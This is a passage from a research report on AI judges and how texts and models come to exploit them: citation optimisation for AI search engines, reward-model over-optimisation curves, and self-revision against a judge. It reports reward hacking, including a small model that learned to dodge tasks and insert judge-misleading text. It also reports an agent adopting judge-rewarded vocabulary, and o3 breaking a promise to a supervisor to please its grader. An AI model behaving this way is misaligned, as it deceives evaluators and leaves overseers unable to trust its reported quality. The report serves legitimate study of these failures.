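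The models' texts were more alike than the students' texts. The most successful student in a game won about 66% of the rounds on average, while the most successful model won about 35%. People differ in skill and motivation far more than copies of one model do. Human annotators judged the models' winning texts to be better written but slightly less relevant to the query.

Students aren't professional publishers either, and the five-round simulation is even simpler. It has only one supplier, so it can't show what happens when thousands of publishers compete, or when a publisher writes for several engines with different rules. The supplier also sees the platform's current defence, which real publishers have to guess. But when Xu, Guo and Xiong told the supplier exactly how the reward worked, the net score fell but stayed well above the score for the warning.

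### Does rewriting work on real engines?

The simulation also starts with five pages already retrieved, and real engines seem to do much of their selecting before that point. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) followed 468,037 citations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Models judged the pages, which people or models could have written. The questions were about American internet providers and a small market for business software.

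Marketing advice often includes adding a block of frequently asked questions. In the larger market, pages with one had 18% more citations than pages without. But among pages of the same website, those with a block had 3% fewer, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both results can be true if heavily cited sites use the block more often. Suppose a famous site has 100 pages with 20 citations each, and 80 of them have the block, while an obscure site has 100 pages with 5 citations each, and 20 have it. Pages with the block then average 17 citations and the others 8, although the block has no effect on either site.

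Pages tended to be cited more when their text closely matched the questions people asked. A title that matched one standard deviation better was associated with 14% more citations. But all the measured features of a page explained only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, whereas how often and how high ChatGPT's own search ranked the page explained 32%. Publishers can't easily act on this, because most of what determines that ranking is unknown.

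The judge is partly swayed by things that aren't on the page. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT fixed product descriptions and told it that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A familiar name could also hurt, as revealing the brand Spectrum lowered its product's chance of a top-three place by 33 percentage points. These were small models, and larger ones may follow such an instruction better.

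Rewriting pages also brought little benefit in experiments. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite product descriptions and web pages, then had the same model answer questions from them. Only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject brought a significant gain. The best method moved a shop's product up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the unedited description first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the questions instead, no method worked.

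As more sellers adopted the two best methods, the average gain shrank towards zero, since only one product can come first. Readers benefit from this mild arms race only if the rewriting improves the descriptions. Both models are old. AutoGEO, which learns an engine's preferences, came later and may do better than these fixed methods.

The evidence still lacks a randomised test on live engines, using real pages that differ in one feature at a time. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) sets out such an experiment but leaves it for future work. The experiment would also need readers to compare the pages blind, as they did for rewritten research papers, to show whether the engine had rewarded an improvement.

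By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate its AI answers, though enforcement is difficult, according to Southern (2026) in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. One common tactic is to publish a list of the best products in a category and rank one's own first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ray, a search marketer, counted a 38% drop in AI Overviews' citations of such lists. Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83% did not mention the brand that had ranked itself first.

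## Models trained or revised on the verdicts of an AI judge

AI developers who use one model's scores to improve another see those scores, whereas publishers and job applicants seldom see the scores that an institution's AI judge gives their texts. This makes the developers' work the clearest setting for learning whether a generator comes to exploit its evaluator. Models do both the writing and the judging in a closed loop, but most of the experiments use chatbot answers, essays or code that nobody submitted to an institution.

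A developer can use the judge to choose among the generator's drafts or guide revisions, leaving the generator itself unchanged. The developer can also train the generator on the judge's scores through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely in everything it writes afterwards.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a generator is optimized more strongly for a judge's scores. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large model's score as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller judges to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. A small judge then picked the answer it scored highest out of *n*, and the large model scored that answer.

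True quality, measured relative to a single unselected answer, followed the formula

*d*(*a* − *bd*)

The constant *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how much the judge's errors reduce it. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers depart from what the original model normally writes. If a procedure always returned one answer that the original model gives once in 100 attempts, its KL divergence would be the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. For the best of *n* drafts, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

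The table uses invented values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Drafts | *d* | True quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at *d* = 2, or about 147 drafts, and then falls, while the judge's score for the chosen draft keeps rising. Ten drafts give 83% of the possible gain. With a worse judge, quality peaks after fewer drafts. If *b* is 0.5, it peaks at about six drafts and reaches only 0.5.

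Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Quality rose higher with larger judges and with judges trained on more comparisons. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in quality, described by a slightly different formula, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so choosing higher-scoring answers would always raise average quality. Quality can fall only if the judge's mistakes become especially common among the highest scores, for example because the judge overrates a rare kind of bad answer.

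### What later work adds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained directly on preferences, without a separate judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the judge's own training limits the gain. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

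√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the generator has used up what the judge knows, and further selection brings no more quality.

The experiments used up to 8,192 drafts and judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best quality reached grew roughly as the theory predicts, with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, although log *M* fitted the smallest judge's results almost as well. Either way, quality rises slowly with more data. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log *M* by only 40%.

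Quality can also fall with as few as two drafts to choose from, if the judge overrates a common fault. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers, where a single draft has an average quality of 0.31. If the judge overrates two rare, poor answers, choosing among more drafts raises average quality to 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. If the judge instead overrates a bad answer that the model gives half the time, average quality drops to 0.18 when the judge chooses between two drafts.

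In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 design with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplied the "true" scores. Smaller Qwen models, trained to imitate it, judged the generators' answers during training. When these judges gave a score without reasoning first, most generators eventually got nearly full marks from them while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

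With judges that reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, but one small generator, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge. The rising scores had made the problem seem solved, and the researchers found the trick when they read the model's answers. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a separate test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the small model's answers over those of a stronger baseline about 90% of the time.

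Two other generators did much worse on that test, so such tricks may not always transfer. But the result shows a weakness in the whole design, including the original 2022 experiment. A larger model's scores can stand in for true quality only as long as the generator hasn't learned to fool that model too. Here, the researchers discovered that it had by reading the answers.

### Revising a draft on a judge's comments

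The experiment closest to a real application used personal essays that people had written for college admission. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. Readers with a background in the humanities rated the versions by the same criteria as the GPT-3.5 judge, without seeing the conversation that produced them.

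The judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores and stayed high, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old.

The inflated scores came partly from the conversation. When a fresh copy of the same model was given only the finished essay, its scores stayed close to the readers'. An admissions office would also see the essay without the conversation, so if a chatbot has raised its score for an applicant's essay from 6 to 9, the increase may mislead only the applicant.

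Judges' comments can also help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one round of revision raised the score from a separate grading model in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Because the grader was also a model, some of the gain may reflect preferences it shares with the judge. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared a judge's comments with a general request to revise. The judge's scores for patent drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with its comments and to 6.33 with the general request, so revision alone could account for 70% of the gain. The researchers warn that a professional might not see the same improvement.

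A judge can do harm if it isn't told what the text is supposed to achieve. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judges saw on seven benchmarks, and on three of them had a model revise its answers in response to the judges. One of the three tested whether answers met requirements such as length and format. Ordinary software checked the results, so no judge could inflate the revisions' scores.

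When the judge saw only the answer, its comments led the model to meet 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. The share of requirements met fell by 14.5 percentage points. A model simply told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56, which raised the share by 2.5 points. In a smaller test over three rounds, the share fell from 85% to 68% with that judge's comments and rose to 90% without comments.

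Hiding the whole task from a judge is an extreme case. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the user's request but not the separate requirements, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On question answering, accuracy fell by 3.7 points when the judge saw the question but not the source material. It fell by 3.0 points when the model was told to revise but given no comments, so the judge's comments may have done little extra harm. On the third benchmark, arithmetic, the bare instruction to revise caused the largest drop, 19.3 points. The drop with the uninformed judge was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

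Giving the judge the missing material didn't always solve the problem. When given all of it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash brought a clear gain only on the first benchmark, while Claude Haiku 4.5 brought gains on all three. A good judge must therefore also be able to use the material.

This harm came from following bad advice rather than from gaming. Applicants face a similar risk because a chatbot that hasn't seen a funder's rules may suggest changes that break them. An applicant who relied on the chatbot to assess the revised version would have no warning.

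### An agent that rewrote its own instructions

A system can also improve itself by rewriting a model's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a system, used mainly to review contracts and legal compliance. One model proposes new instructions, another carries out the task with them, and the system keeps changes that improve the measured results.

In one case, the rewritten instructions made the model adopt vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The judge then passed 80.0% of its explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model became no better at finding defects. In another, a correct finding was marked wrong because of a data error, and the system deleted the rules that had produced it. Revising a system on a judge's verdicts can therefore turn an occasional judging error into a permanent fault in the system.

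Wahi tried to improve an AI judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions. With the first version, the judge matched the reference score for 25 of 54 repositories. After four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules, it matched 23. The sixth version kept the same criteria but made the judge write its reasons before its score, and it matched 28.

Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice about what to value but can't avoid a fixed order of output. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each version had a single run, the best and first versions differ by three repositories, and a model calibrated on engineers' ratings supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

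The system now uses fixed checks, written in ordinary code, that no model can override. They limit the size of each change, look for forbidden instructions and confirm that the output still has the required format. The system then reruns its tests and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate.

Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the fixed checks and an AI reviewer but made results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others are weaker evidence that the safeguards help, because the model proposing changes was allowed to add more examples than the checks accepted. Wahi reports no comparison with the same system without the safeguards.

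The repeated tests also can't show whether the system learned to exploit the AI judge. On the largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 held-back cases. This suggests that the system hadn't just memorised its examples. But an AI judge scored both groups, so a trick that raised the judge's scores on every case would have produced the same result. Detecting such a trick would take an independent measure, such as a lawyer's assessment of the contracts.

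### Learning to please the grader

Training on many graders could teach a model to work out what each grader rewards and produce it, which is a broader skill than any single trick. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's wishes or its developers' by changing what it believed those wishes were. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and the developers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Any difference in how the two copies then behave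 shows whose wishes the model follows.

They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of its reinforcement learning, in a run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader wants honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
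|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the first belief didn't make it less honest. The second belief made it far more honest, apparently because it now thought the grader was looking for honesty.

The researchers also tested choices that don't affect quality, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. There was much less change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which is evidence against the idea that later stages are simply more likely to follow whatever they have read. But the increase in siding with the grader was clear in only two of the four main tests, and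 results were mixed in the other two.

These were unfinished versions of one older model, so the figures don't show how often current products behave this way. The tests also involved only coding, not applications or research papers. If the behavior carries over to applications, an applicant could get a letter aimed at the employer's AI judge without asking for one. The model would still need some information about what that judge rewards, which it might take from a job advertisement or a published rubric.

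### Training compared with applicants' trial and error

The main condition for this kind of exploitation is an evaluator whose mistakes follow a pattern that others can learn, and hiring and peer review both meet it. For example, the AI judges in the résumé experiments consistently favoured AI wording. But applicants usually have much less to learn from than a model in training does.

| | Training on a judge's scores | Practising on a chatbot | Learning from real decisions |
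|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model, for every later user | One text | The applicant's next submission |
| Number of verdicts | Often hundreds of thousands | From a few to a few hundred | One per submission |
| What the writer learns | A score for every attempt | Scores and comments | Often only yes or no |
| Judge | The one being optimised against, usually unchanged | Often not the one that decides | May change, and may be a person |

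In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores in the training runs with reasoning judges rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. At least 1,024 answers were scored per step, so the judges had given more than 700,000 verdicts by then. In one study of Freelancer.com's writing tool, employers contacted about 7% of applicants. If a better letter raised that to 10%, a freelancer would have to send about 1,350 applications with each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A training run can collect as many scores as those roughly 2,700 applications in three steps.

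Applicants can get more feedback by practising on a chatbot, as researchers did when they revised conference papers with an AI reviewer. Someone who compares five or ten drafts is probably on the rising part of the over-optimisation curve, where following a reasonable judge improves the text. Software that writes and scores hundreds of drafts could pass the peak, and the applicant might send a worse letter with a higher practice score.

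Whether that letter also does well with the employer depends on how much the two judges' weaknesses overlap. The evidence is mixed. The trick learned by Llama-3.1-8B also worked on a judge it hadn't been trained against, but in the study of single paragraphs from research papers, an edit's effect on one evaluator's score didn't predict its effect on another's. Blatant deception may transfer more easily than subtle changes in wording. An employer that periodically changed its judge would make practice less useful, but would still be vulnerable to weaknesses that most models share.

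A fixed judge also lets a writer keep improving against it. In the simulated contest among web publishers, the platform changed its defence after every round, so the supplier's best response kept changing too. Conferences and funders could change their judges between competitions, but they would have to test each new one, and applicants may find a changing standard unfair.

Training could also become harder to distinguish from trial and error. A company that writes applications for thousands of clients could pool the decisions they receive and train its model on which letters succeeded. It would then have enough verdicts to find weaknesses in the AI judges that no single applicant could find, and every client would benefit without having to learn what they are.
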